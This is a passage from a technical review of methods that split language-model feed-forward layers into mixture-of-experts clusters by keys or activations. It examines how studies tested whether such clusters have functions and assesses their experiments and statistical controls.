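The experiment is a weak test of whether keys predict joint firing, because Zhu and colleagues clustered the up vectors instead of the more informative gate vectors. Each expert also had 1,376 neurons with 8 experts per layer, or 688 with 16, compared with 32 in MoEfication. Even a good clustering would have had to combine many unrelated groups to make experts that large. Billions of tokens of training then changed the keys that had determined the split. The result shows which starting point trained best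 in this set-up, but it is much weaker evidence about the structure of the original model.

Even so, *DIVE into MoE* (2025) adopted the random split as its baseline because of these reported results. One variant in *LLaMA-MoE v2* (2024) still divides the neurons evenly without clustering them. The other ranks neurons by importance and puts those that most experts would share into an expert that always runs.

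### Separating the neurons that are always active

Newer methods for gated models usually first set aside such always-running neurons. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, argue that key clustering scatters consistently active neurons over many experts, so the router has to run most of them. They record the ten neurons with the largest activations, positive or negative, on each token of a small text sample. The neurons recorded most often form shared experts, which run on every token. Balanced clustering groups the rest by the tokens on which they were recorded. The neuron closest to the centre of each group represents it in the router. The model computes the activations of these representatives and runs the groups whose representatives score highest, so the router needs no training.

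In the standard set-up for Llama-2 7B, each layer has eight experts. Three shared experts always run and the router picks three of the other five, so the model skips a quarter of its feed-forward neurons. Pei and colleagues compared this with several earlier methods, each after brief fine-tuning on 2,048 text samples. The table lists the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. G-MoEfication adapts MoEfication to models without ReLU by replacing skipped experts' output with typical values instead of zero.

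| Method | Grouping | Router | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoEfication | Key clusters | Trained predictor | 35.2 |
| MoEfication | Key clusters | Representative neurons | 37.3 |
| G-MoEfication | Key clusters | Trained predictor | 36.4 |
| G-MoEfication | Key clusters | Representative neurons | 39.2 |
| EMoE | Key clusters | Average key | 43.1 |
| Pei and colleagues | Activation clusters and shared experts | Representative neurons | 44.0 |

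With the same kind of router, the new activation-based grouping beats key clusters by 4.8 to 6.7 points. Pei and colleagues attribute this to grouping neurons by use instead of by weights. But their method also has shared experts, which run the most active neurons on every token, and the key-based versions had none. The gain might come entirely from the shared experts rather than from how the method groups the remaining neurons.

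EMoE's score also makes key clustering seem a less likely cause of the MMLU gap. EMoE groups neurons by their keys too, yet on MMLU it comes within a point of the new method and beats MoEfication by 8 points. The new method's lead over EMoE is larger on other benchmarks, for example 69.4% against 60.8% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. LLaMA-MoE scored 25.8% on HellaSwag in the same experiments, about the same as guessing among four options, so its approach clearly depends on long training after the split.

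Pei and colleagues also misreport the earlier evidence. They write that MoEfication's parameter-based groups performed better than its co-activation groups, but the T5-Large results show a near tie, and MoEfication's creators preferred the co-activation graph.

Another problem is that the activation records are sparse. The sample has eight passages of 2,048 tokens, and each token adds ten entries, which makes 163,840 entries in total, or an average of about 15 for each of the layer's 11,008 neurons. The shared experts take the neurons with the most entries, so the remaining neurons average fewer. The method compares two neurons by counting the tokens on which their records differ. Two neurons with five entries each and none in common differ on 10 tokens, while two neurons with 200 entries each and 150 in common differ on 100. The method treats the first pair as more alike, although only the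 second pair tends to be active together. It may therefore group neurons simply because they are rarely recorded.

### ExpertWeaver

ExpertWeaver, the 2026 method of Zhao and colleagues, avoids some of this by using each neuron's average gate activation on samples from many tasks instead of a short list of top neurons. It also adapts the number of shared experts to the layer. Let $r$ be the share of specialised neurons, here those whose standard deviation between tasks is above 0.6 times their mean. The share of neurons that go into shared experts is

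$$\alpha=0.7-0.5\,r$$

If 40% of a layer's neurons are specialised, half become shared, so 32 of the layer's 64 experts run on every token. To skip a quarter of the neurons, the model runs 48 experts in total, so the router picks 16 of the remaining 32.

Although activations determine the groups, the router goes back to the weights. It uses the average-key score, with gate vectors as the keys.

Without further training, ExpertWeaver averaged 60.4% on five benchmarks with LLaMA3-8B, compared with 57.2% for CMoE, an earlier version of the method by Pei and colleagues. The original model scored 72.8%, so skipping a quarter of the neurons still lowered the average by 12.4 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell from 75.2% to 67.0%. T5-Large lost far less while skipping 80% of its neurons, which illustrates how much MoEfication's success depended on sparse ReLU activations and on models fine-tuned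 for a single task.

Zhao and colleagues did not test key clusters in these benchmarks, but they did compare starting points for further training. Over the first 5,000 steps (about 20 billion tokens), ExpertWeaver had a lower loss than both a random start and a LLaMA-MoE start. It is unclear which split they used for LLaMA-MoE, because they describe that method as clustering the parameters, whereas its final models used random groups. The comparison at least suggests that a random split is not always the best preparation for training, although the LLaMA-MoE results might suggest that it is.

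### Overlapping experts in image models

Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, grouped the inputs instead of the neurons. They worked with DeiT, a family of image transformers whose tokens are image patches. They recorded the activations for each token and clustered tokens with similar activations, using an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. For each cluster, they built an expert from the neurons whose activations varied most within it, adding neurons until these covered 80% of the total variance. A neuron can belong to several experts, and the method deletes neurons that belong to none.

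After fine-tuning, the largest model, DeiT-B, classified 80.1% of test images correctly, compared with 81.7% for the original and 77.6% for Berisha and colleagues' own version of MoEfication. It saved 36% of the computation, and MoEfication saved 35%. The result may be evidence against strict partitions. If a neuron responds to several patterns, as the key-value study of Wikipedia text suggested, forcing it into a single group loses information, whether the grouping uses keys or activations. The result is not evidence against key clustering, because Berisha and colleagues describe MoEfication as a method based on co-activation graphs.

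The algorithm also found no clusters of tokens in the first six layers of DeiT-B, so Berisha and colleagues did not split those layers. Balanced k-means would have returned a full set of groups for them. Tokens that do not cluster can still activate neurons in groups, but the result is a reason to check each layer before splitting it.

### When to use keys and when to use activations

No study described here isolates the effect of the grouping in a modern gated model. A clean experiment would put the same highly active neurons into shared experts and divide the rest in three ways: by gate vectors, by activations and at random. It would then test every version with the true activations and with the same trained router. For now, the T5-Large comparison is the fairest. In it, key clusters do much better than random groups, and as well as activation-based groups when the router is good.

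If the main goal is to save computation, activations are probably the better choice, at least for finding the neurons that should always run. Keys cannot identify these neurons reliably, because a neuron's firing rate depends on the average input. Clustering by keys needs no data, but this advantage is smaller in practice because a trained router needs recorded activations anyway. With the average-key score, which needs no data, key clusters did worse than random groups on two of the three T5-Large tasks.

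However, activation-based groups depend on the sample. When Pei and colleagues switched from Wikipedia passages to C4, a collection of web pages, the model's perplexity rose from 5.92 to 7.04 on Wikipedia text and fell from 11.21 to 9.17 on C4. These are changes of almost a fifth, though they call the results consistent across sources. Zhao and colleagues lost 1.2 points on average when they replaced their task samples with C4, and 3.1 points when they used only a quarter of the tasks. Berisha and colleagues repeated the extraction for a smaller DeiT model with different random samples. The standard deviation of the final accuracy between runs was 2.3 points with 320 images and 0.2 with 2,560. Someone who knows what text or images a model will process can benefit from this dependence by recording activations on that material.

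Clustering keys is the better way to test whether the trained weights themselves contain groups. Neurons grouped by their activations will fire together on similar text almost by definition, whereas neurons grouped by their keys might not. Keys can also be used to group neurons that rarely fire. For example, a neuron that responds only to Finnish legal terms will be silent throughout a sample of English web pages, so its activation record will look like that of every other silent neuron, but its key will still differ from theirs.

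## Testing whether a cluster has a function

Neurons that fire together may not share a function, so researchers also test clusters against functions defined in advance. They label individual neurons by function, such as telling two senses of a word apart, and then check whether neurons with the same label tend to be in the same clusters. Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind in their 2023 paper on emergent modularity, where they labelled the neurons in the encoder of a T5 model.

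### Labelling the neurons

The tests cover three broad functions, divided into 576 sub-functions. Each sub-function involves distinguishing two kinds of text. For word meaning, there are 529 pairs of senses of the same word, with 100 sentences for each sense. For factual knowledge, there are 39 relations between things, with 400 statements each, some true and some made false by swapping in the wrong person, place or object. The last eight sub-functions are classification tasks, such as judging film reviews (SST-2) or spotting paraphrases (MRPC).

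To score a neuron on a sub-function, Zhang and colleagues ranked the texts by the neuron's highest activation in each, from highest to lowest. The score is the average precision of this ranking. At each text of the first kind, one calculates what share of the texts up to and including it are of that kind, and then averages these shares. Suppose the ranking contains four sentences, two for each sense, and alternates between the senses, starting with the first. The shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. A perfect neuron scores 1 and a useless one about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also scored the reversed ranking and kept the higher score, so a neuron that reliably has low activation on one kind of text also scores well.

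In each layer, the 1% of neurons with the highest scores received the label for that sub-function, which is about 31 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of T5-Base. Because the quota is fixed, every sub-function has labelled neurons in every layer, even if none of them is a good indicator of it. With 100 sentences per sense, the top 1% of uninformative neurons would score roughly 0.6 or more by chance.

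However, the best neurons scored clearly higher in the trained model than in untrained ones, so the labels are not just luck. Sub-functions of the same kind also shared more labelled neurons than sub-functions of different kinds. In untrained models, the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance. Still, some neurons had labels for both knowledge and tasks.

A label only describes what a neuron responds to. A neuron that fires on sentences about rivers will help separate the two senses of "bank", but the model may not use it for that. The score ignores value vectors, so it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output.

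### Counting labels in clusters

Zhang and colleagues used the MoEfication method to split each layer into 16 clusters of 192 neurons, then counted the labels in each cluster. If labels fell on neurons at random, each cluster would receive about a sixteenth of them. For word meaning, that is 529 × 31 / 16, or about 1,025 labels. They called a cluster functional if the probability of getting a count at least as high as its own by chance was below 0.001.

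The fewer labels there are, the further a cluster must exceed the average to pass. Under a normal approximation, a cluster needs about 9% more than the expected number for word meaning, over a third more for knowledge, which has only 39 sub-functions, and almost twice the expected number for the eight tasks.

The table gives the share of clusters that passed in T5, with random partitions for comparison. The last two columns show how concentrated the labels were in the clusters that passed, where 1 means an even spread.

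| Function | Random clusters, untrained model | Random clusters, trained model | MoEfication clusters, trained model | Concentration, random clusters (trained) | Concentration, MoEfication clusters (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 1.6% | 25.2% | 33.8% | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Knowledge | 0.1% | 6.1% | 21.4% | 1.03 | 2.69 |
| Tasks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 12.0% | 0.22 | 3.28 |

Random clusters of a trained model pass so often because the labels for different sense pairs are not independent. In the extreme case, the same 31 neurons would each have all 529 labels. A random cluster would then contain about two of these neurons, and one that contained three by chance would have 1,587 labels, 55% more than expected, and pass easily. A pass rate of 25% is roughly what one would expect if the number of labels per neuron had a standard deviation of 11, instead of the 2.3 that independence implies.

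This also explains much of the drop from 25.2% to 0.7% in the random column. A neuron can have at most eight task labels, so a few neurons are less able to push the count over the threshold, which is also higher. The difference between the baselines is therefore not evidence that tasks are more modular than word meaning.

The share of functional clusters is a poor measure of modularity. If all the labels in a layer gathered in a single cluster, only one cluster in 16, or 6%, would be functional. The concentration of labels in functional clusters is more informative. For word meaning, the 25.2% of clusters that were functional in the random partitions contained about 30% of the labels, while the 33.8% that were functional in the MoEfication partition contained about two thirds. The concentration for tasks can be as low as 0.22, even though functional clusters have more labels than average,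 because the calculation counts a layer without any functional cluster as zero.

An analysis in the paper's appendix avoids the problem of dependent labels by testing one sub-function at a time. Each sub-function's 31 labels belong to 31 different neurons, so a random partition scatters them independently. To pass, a cluster needs about 8 of the 31 labelled neurons, when chance would give it two. Only 0.1% of random clusters passed, as expected. In the MoEfication partition, 3.0% passed for word meaning, 3.8% for knowledge and 3.9% for tasks, or roughly one cluster for every two layers. Labelled neurons therefore do gather, but in many layers no cluster has a large share of them.

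This is the paper's best evidence that the clusters relate to something meaningful in the text, but it is not independent of co-activation. Two neurons with identical activations get identical scores on all 576 sub-functions, so any method that groups neurons that fire together will also group neurons with similar labels.

Zhang and colleagues also did not apply MoEfication to an untrained model. They tested the untrained model only with random partitions, so one cannot tell how much of the gathering comes from training and how much would appear in any network that receives such inputs.

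### Which method made the clusters?

The 2023 paper says only that it used "the same method" as MoEfication, not whether it clustered the keys or cut the co-activation graph. If the groups came from the graph, the results are direct evidence only about neurons with similar activations, not about keys.

The appendix gives the amount of noise, the training settings and the number of random partitions, but nothing about the grouping method. The guide to *Modularity Analysis*, the code released with the paper, lists scripts for scoring neurons and testing clusters but does not name the method either.

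The clusters in the 2023 damage test seem somewhat more likely to have come from key clustering than from a co-activation graph. The T5 example in the MoEfication code that Zhang and colleagues released clusters keys, and by default it makes 96 clusters per layer, the same number as in the damage test. A co-activation graph also requires recording neuron activations as the model processes text, and the 2023 paper doesn't mention doing this to form clusters. But the MoEfication paper used the graph in its main T5 experiments. The clustering method is therefore too uncertain to treat the test's results as established facts about key clusters.

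### Adding noise to whole clusters

A stronger test is to disturb a group of neurons and see what the model can no longer do. Zhang and colleagues divided each of the last four encoder layers into 96 clusters and ranked them by their neurons' scores on four tasks. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every activation in the top-ranked clusters. Disturbing 10% of the clusters in these layers, about 3% of all clusters in the encoder, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to about the level of guessing.

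For comparison, Zhang and colleagues disturbed the same number of individual neurons, chosen at random or by their scores. Disturbing clusters did more damage than disturbing the highest-scoring neurons, but only when the proportion disturbed was above 6%. They concluded that the damage was greater because the neurons in a cluster cooperate.

There are other possible explanations. Noise does not simply remove a neuron. In a T5-Base layer, an average token activates about 83 neurons, while the noise gives non-zero activations to about 307, many of them negative, which ReLU never allows. If each noise value $\epsilon_i$ has variance 4, the average squared length of the error in the layer's output is

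$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_i \epsilon_i v_i\Big\|^2=4\sum_i\|v_i\|^2$$

Neurons with longer value vectors cause larger errors, whatever their function. If the value vectors in a cluster also point in similar directions, the errors add up along those directions, which may do more harm than the same amount of noise spread across many directions. Both effects can occur even if the neurons don't work together.

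The experiment also lacks a control with random clusters ranked in the same way. This control would divide the layer into 96 random groups, rank them by the same scores, and add noise to the top 10%. If this did as much damage, the MoEfication grouping would not be responsible. Less damage could still be due to the MoEfication clusters containing more high-scoring neurons. A better control would match each neuron in a disturbed cluster with one elsewhere in the layer that has a similar score and a value vector of similar length, then add noise to the matched neurons instead. Any remaining difference in damage would be due to the grouping.

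Another problem is that accuracy also fell on five tasks that Zhang and colleagues had not used to rank the clusters. They took this as a sign that the clusters matter beyond the original tasks, but accuracy would also fall if the clusters contained neurons that the whole model depends on. Such neurons may be common. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons in language models that stay highly active across different tasks.

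Zhang and colleagues ran a more selective test on Switch Transformer, a variant of T5 that had experts built in before training. They fine-tuned it on small samples of seven tasks, using either only the functional experts for each task or only an equal number of other experts. Average accuracy was 74.5% with the functional experts, 72.8% with the others, and 73.2% with no restriction. The difference between the two groups of experts was largest on MNLI (56.2% against 50.9%) and close to zero on two other tasks. So the choice of experts matters somewhat, but Switch Transformer learned to use its experts during training, whereas T5's neurons were grouped into clusters afterwards.

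### Do clusters settle before neurons?

Zhang and colleagues also trained a T5-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000 steps. They grouped the neurons using the final model and applied the same groups to every earlier copy. For each sub-function, they then ranked the clusters by their neurons' average score and measured the correlation between each copy's ranking and the next copy's. For clusters, the correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, but individual neurons did not stabilise until about 75%. Zhang and colleagues inferred that a transformer's modules form first and the functions of its individual neurons settle later.

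An average is usually steadier than the numbers that go into it, so averaging might seem to explain the result. But averaging alone is not enough. In a random group of unrelated neurons, averaging shrinks the stable and the changing parts of the scores equally, so the correlation between copies stays about the same. Only if neurons in a cluster have a stable part in common does the average bring it out. Let $s$ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from this common part, and let $\rho_s$ and $\rho_o$ be the correlations between copies for the common part and for the rest. For clusters of $n$ neurons, the correlation between the averages is

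$$\rho_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{s\,\rho_s+(1-s)\,\rho_o/n}{s+(1-s)/n}$$

If the common part makes up 5% of the variance and never changes, and the rest has a correlation of 0.5, single neurons have a correlation of 0.53, but clusters of 192 neurons reach 0.96. Random clusters of the same size would stay near 0.53.

The random partitions in the paper stabilised notably later than the MoEfication clusters, which is consistent with this account. Neurons that end up in the same cluster must therefore have something lasting in common early in training. But as the example shows, what they share could be a small part of what each neuron does, and the gap between 15% and 75% may make the order of events look more dramatic than it is.

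A ranking can also be far from its final form even when the correlation between neighbouring copies is high. If the correlation were 0.9 over every 5,000 steps and the changes were unrelated, it would fall to about 0.35 over 50,000 steps. Comparing each copy directly with the final model would show when the final ranking emerged.

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, studied a much earlier period, recording every step at the start of training in Pythia-410M, a small language model. For each of 14 tasks, they identified the 1% of neurons with the most influence on the answer. Two closely related grammar tasks, agreement with regular nouns and with irregular nouns, shared 14% of these neurons after the first step. The overlap rose to more than half by about step 80, mostly in two sudden jumps. During the first jump, the shared set grew by 71% in one run and 121% in another, but kept only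 60% and 44% of its earlier members, respectively. Li and Li did not cluster the neurons, but their results are another example of group-level structure appearing while individual neurons are still changing roles.

### Key clusters in an image model and Mistral 7B

Pochinkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence about keys because they clustered the input weights of their two models, the image model ViT-Base and Mistral 7B.

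They selected neurons that were unusually active on one target kind of input, such as images of people or medical papers, compared with a broad mixture of inputs, rather than scoring neurons on pairs of senses. Each neuron's score is the ratio of its average absolute activations on the two sets. The printed formula divides activity on the mixture by activity on the target, which would give the highest scores to neurons that respond least to the target relative to the mixture. Removing the selected neurons did lower accuracy on the target, so the fraction is probably printed upside down.

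For each kind of input, the researchers selected enough neurons that removing them caused a chosen loss of accuracy. On average, this required 12.5% of the neurons in ViT and 3.4% in Mistral. To compare the selected neurons with the clusters, they selected the same proportion of neurons in every layer, counted how many fell into each cluster, and sorted the clusters from highest count to lowest. A curve shows what share of the selected neurons the first cluster contains, then the first two, and so on. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and close to 1 if they are all in one cluster. For example, if four clusters contain 6, 2, 0 and 0 selected neurons, the curve reaches 75% after the first cluster and 100% after the second, and the area is 0.81.

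Even if the selected neurons were scattered at random, the area would be above 0.5, because some clusters would contain more of them than others. In ViT, a cluster contains four selected neurons on average. Random scattering would put seven or eight in some clusters and one or none in others, which gives an area of about 0.63. For Mistral, the area from random scattering is about 0.64. Only areas above these values are evidence that the selected neurons gather in key clusters.

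As a baseline, Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on an untrained version of each model, clustering its random keys and selecting its most responsive neurons. The T5 study lacks this comparison. In both models, the selected neurons were more concentrated after training, so training seems to give neurons with similar keys more similar preferences. The evidence is limited because they used only one random initialisation per model and ran no statistical test. Shuffling the cluster labels among neurons with similar firing rates would again be a useful control, because the ratio is least reliable for rarely active neurons.

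The match between keys and preferences was strongest in the early layers of ViT, while in Mistral it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that co-activation predicts the kind of input less well in the middle of a model. Zhao and colleagues found many specialised neurons in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and mostly universal ones at both ends. If Mistral is similar, a lack of specialised neurons probably does not explain the weaker match in its middle layers. Keys might be a worse guide to specialisation there, or the clustering might have used the less informative of Mistral's two sets of input weights.

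If the neurons selected for two categories overlapped in an untrained model, they tended to overlap in the trained one too. Pochinkov and colleagues see this as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network contains useful parts before training begins. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs produce similar activations in any network. Abstracts and full papers from the medical archive PubMed share much of their vocabulary, so even neurons with random weights will respond to them alike. Li and Li's results fit this explanation. The two grammar tasks already shared 15% of their most influential neurons before any training, and around 40% of each task's neurons were in the first layer, where the input is still close to the words.

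Training increased the overlap between the two vehicle categories in ViT, which had been small, and reduced most of the extreme overlaps between unrelated categories.

Removing the selected neurons from Mistral sometimes mainly affected the targeted subject. Without the neurons selected for PubMed's full papers, the model kept 65% of its original accuracy on exam questions in professional medicine but 98% in professional law. In other cases, the removal did more damage elsewhere. Removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of the original, while removing those selected for the proceedings themselves only reduced it to 78%. However, Pochinkov and colleagues chose the neurons individually and did not remove whole key clusters. Removing a set of neurons can selectively impair one ability even if the set is scattered across many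 clusters.

### Tests in newer models

Recent studies have found stronger signs of specialisation, but they selected neurons by activity or influence. Li and Li report that Han and colleagues (2026) examined six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on tasks in four domains, including language and physical reasoning. For each task, they took the most influential 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with those from a slightly altered input. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains. The T5 experiment did not show this kind of selective damage. The test would be easy to repeat with key clusters, by choosing the clusters with the most influential neurons and comparing them with random clusters chosen in the same way.

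*Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) similarly found that the top 5% of neurons for seven abilities were largely distinct, although those for translation and linguistic ability overlapped more than expected by chance. The paper leaves sorting the neurons into separate groups to future research. *NEAT* (2025) does switch off whole clusters to see whether knowledge of a concept is localised, but it groups neurons by how strongly they respond to that concept, so it doesn't test whether the keys alone would have revealed the same groups.

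All these studies depend on categories that people chose, which may not match how functions are divided within a model. Yu and colleagues therefore derive the functions from the data. They start with a table of average activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each text sample, and sort the neurons and samples into matching groups at the same time. The method moves one neuron or sample at a time to the group that most improves a combined measure of high activity within groups and balanced group sizes. They then interpret each group of neurons through the texts matched with it. Unlike key clusters, these groups can span several layers. But the method assigns every neuron and sample to exactly one group, so the lack of overlap between its modules follows from the method and is not evidence about the model.

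*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the T5 results would hold in newer models without built-in experts. It found that neurons in such models tend to respond to more unrelated things than neurons inside trained experts do. It argues that any group of neurons in these models therefore performs many computations at once, partly because the neurons fire on almost all tokens. In T5, only a few percent of neurons fire on a token, which makes it easier for a cluster to have a recognisable function. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the labelling test on key clusters in a large gated model, where it would be most informative.

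## What fine-tuning gains say about the clusters

EMoE tests key clusters by fine-tuning a model with only some of them active. If fine-tuning works better with the highest-scoring key clusters, but not with random clusters of the same size, the key clusters must have some structure that the random ones lack. This argument is indirect because it relies on the fine-tuned model's test scores, not on what the neurons do.

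### Training with some clusters switched off

In the main language experiments of *Emergent Mixture-of-Experts*, the first version of the EMoE paper, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) split one or two feed-forward layers near the end of the model into 64 key clusters each. For every token, the model ran the 16 or 32 clusters whose average keys scored highest and added their outputs without weighting them. The average keys come from the existing weights, so the method adds no parameters.

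The most informative experiments use low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number. With $r=8$, as here, the correction to a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights has 16,384 trainable numbers instead of about a million.

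Qiu and colleagues applied these corrections only to the attention layers, so the keys, values and clusters did not change during fine-tuning. The only difference from ordinary LoRA was that the model skipped some clusters. A skipped neuron adds nothing to the layer's output, and the error signal that adjusts the attention weights does not pass through it.

### Key clusters against random clusters

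The deciding comparison used BERT-Large on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, with three random seeds per task. The table gives the average score over all six tasks, plus the scores and standard deviations across seeds for the two tasks whose scores changed most.

| Neurons that ran during training | CoLA | RTE | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary LoRA) | 63.40 ± 0.62 | 72.92 ± 1.64 | 83.69 |
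| Highest-scoring key clusters | 65.33 ± 0.40 | 75.21 ± 1.62 | 84.61 |
| Highest-scoring random clusters | 63.26 ± 0.39 | 72.56 ± 1.06 | 83.59 |
| Lowest-scoring key clusters | 63.08 ± 1.09 | 71.72 ± 0.34 | 83.21 |
| Lowest-scoring random clusters | 63.17 ± 0.98 | 71.96 ± 0.74 | 83.35 |

Key clusters beat ordinary LoRA by 0.92 points and random clusters by 1.02. If the six tasks vary independently, the deviations between seeds give the 1.02-point difference a standard error of about 0.2, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it. But three runs are very few for estimating a deviation, and the 0.00 reported for random clusters on SST-2 is surely a coincidence.

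The gain is also uneven. CoLA, RTE and MRPC account for 93% of it, while two of the other three tasks improved by only 0.03 points. The 2.29-point gain on RTE amounts to about six of the 277 sentence pairs in the development set. The 1.93-point gain on CoLA is more convincing because it is at least three times the deviation between seeds.

One score in the key-cluster average comes from a variant labelled "EMoE+LN" in another table of the paper. Using the standard version's score instead lowers the average by only 0.02 points. But the variant gained just 0.33 points on these six tasks, so the size of the improvement seems to depend on details that have little to do with the clusters.

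The comparison with random clusters also has a confound. Random clusters group unrelated neurons, but the average-key score is probably also worse at finding the active ones among them, as the coverage estimates for SST-2 suggested. A fairer control would choose random clusters by their true activations. Another would keep each token's most active neurons regardless of cluster. If that raised the scores just as much, the benefit would come from leaving out weakly active neurons rather than from the grouping.

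### The gain remains when every cluster runs again

After training, Qiu and colleagues merged the clusters back into an ordinary layer by running all of them. They also tried the reverse, training a model with all the clusters and skipping some only at test time. The averages cover nine tests, five of which use text from different sources than the training data.

| Training | Testing | Average |
|---|---|---|
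| All neurons | All neurons | 72.12 |
| All neurons | Selected clusters | 72.14 |
| Selected clusters | Selected clusters | 72.96 |
| Selected clusters | All neurons | 72.96 |

Skipping clusters at test time makes almost no difference, so the improvement must come from the attention corrections that the model learned while some clusters were off. This is convenient in practice, because the finished model keeps its original architecture. But the experiment therefore provides no evidence that using separate modules helps a model answer questions better.

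The caption of the merging results names BERT-Large, but the baseline scores of 86.83 on MRPC and 78.70 on RTE are exactly those given elsewhere in the paper for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. BERT-Large scored 89.97 and 72.92. The merging test and the comparison with random clusters therefore probably used different models. A pruning experiment provides some of the missing evidence for BERT-Large. With all 64 clusters kept after training, the model scored 65.26 on CoLA, almost the same as EMoE's 65.33.

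Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to a reduction in negative transfer, in which knowledge from pre-training interferes with learning a new task. They suggest that the skipped neurons carry such knowledge and that the attention weights learn better without them. As evidence, they cite worse results from training with the 16 lowest-scoring clusters than with 16 high-scoring ones.

That evidence is weak, because the coverage test showed that low-scoring clusters contain few active neurons. Training with those clusters alone removes most of what the layer normally contributes, which could lower the score even if no neuron is harmful. If the skipped neurons carried harmful knowledge, one might also expect the score to fall when they run again, but it did not fall after merging. They could still interfere with learning without affecting the final answers. To test this, one could compare the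 error signals that pass through the skipped neurons with those from the rest of the layer, to see whether they push the attention weights in conflicting directions.

### Pruning, noise and other explanations

The fine-tuning gain apparently depends on letting the choice of clusters change from token to token. When Qiu and colleagues removed the least selected clusters before training, BERT-Large scored between 63.21 and 63.52 on CoLA, about the same as ordinary LoRA. This makes it unlikely that permanently removing neurons the task does not need would help just as much.

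The same experiment suggests that the layer matters little for CoLA. Removing 60 of its 64 clusters before training lowered the score by only 0.19 points. When the researchers pruned after training instead, the model kept its full gain with 16 clusters and some of it with four. A layer that affects the answers so little is a poor place to test whether its clusters have useful functions.

Skipping clusters might also act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Qiu and colleagues compared EMoE with adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, and with GMoE, an earlier method that copies a whole feed-forward layer several times and trains a router to choose among the copies. All of the model's weights were trainable in these experiments. The table shows the change from ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over five tasks.

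| Model | Added noise | GMoE | Key clusters, trained router | Key clusters, average-key score (EMoE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | +0.85 | +0.63 | +1.01 | +0.87 |
| BERT-Large | −0.24 | +0.09 | +0.25 | +0.62 |
| GPT2-Small | −0.21 | +0.43 | +0.57 | +0.92 |

On BERT-Base, noise helped as much as EMoE, so that result is not evidence of structure. On the other two models, noise slightly hurt performance while EMoE still helped. Regularisation usually helps most when training data are scarce, but EMoE's advantage on GPT2-XL was smaller with a tenth of the data (0.47 points) than with all of it (0.74 points). Both results count against a simple regularisation effect. The closest control would be to run 16 key clusters chosen at random for each token, which would disturb training in much the same way without using the scores.

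GMoE is a problem for the argument because its experts start as identical copies and do not divide the neurons. In image classification tests with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, it raised the accuracy of the smaller of two models from 70.90% to 71.45%, while EMoE raised it to 71.58%. Some of EMoE's benefit may therefore come from having selectable experts, whatever they contain. However, GMoE also adds parameters, which may account for some of its gain.

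How a model chooses which clusters to use may matter as much as the clusters themselves. With LoRA on BERT-Large, EMoE gained 0.74 points over eight tasks, but the same key clusters with a trained router gained only 0.02, even though the two methods had captured nearly the same share of active neurons. If the clusters alone were responsible for the gain, the router should not have made such a difference. On GPT2-XL, the gains were much closer, at 0.84 and 0.77.

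Finally, EMoE had more settings to tune than ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods had three learning rates to choose from, but EMoE could also use one or two split layers and run 16 or 32 clusters, which makes four combinations. Even if all four were no better than ordinary LoRA, picking the best one for each task would raise the six-task average by about 0.3 points, given the deviations between seeds on BERT-Large. That is a third of the reported gain, and the GLUE scores come from validation data, so no separate test set corrects for this selection. But Qiu and colleagues also tried 16 and 32 clusters on three tasks, with various numbers running, and EMoE beat ordinary fine-tuning in every setting, so lucky choices are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

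### More layers and larger models

The gain disappeared when Qiu and colleagues split every second layer of the 48-layer GPT2-XL. Ordinary LoRA averaged 78.87 on four tasks. Splitting one or two late layers gave 80.14, or 79.85 without scores borrowed from the EMoE+LN variant. Splitting every second layer gave 79.36 when limited to the second half of the model and 78.17 when applied throughout. The likely reason is that selecting clusters by score sometimes leaves out useful neurons, and these errors add up from layer to layer, so the drop doesn't show that the other layers lack clusters. However, mild regularisation would produce the same pattern, since a small disturbance can help and a large one can hurt.

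Other studies disagree about where experts are most useful. In LLaMA-MoE, Zhu and colleagues found that experts in deeper layers were more specialized for particular kinds of text, and suggested splitting only the later layers. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion for models that process images and text. In the last layer of their models, most tokens were routed to the same expert, while in early layers tokens were spread about equally across all the experts. Neither study's experts were key clusters, so EMoE's choice of late layers has little support beyond its own results.

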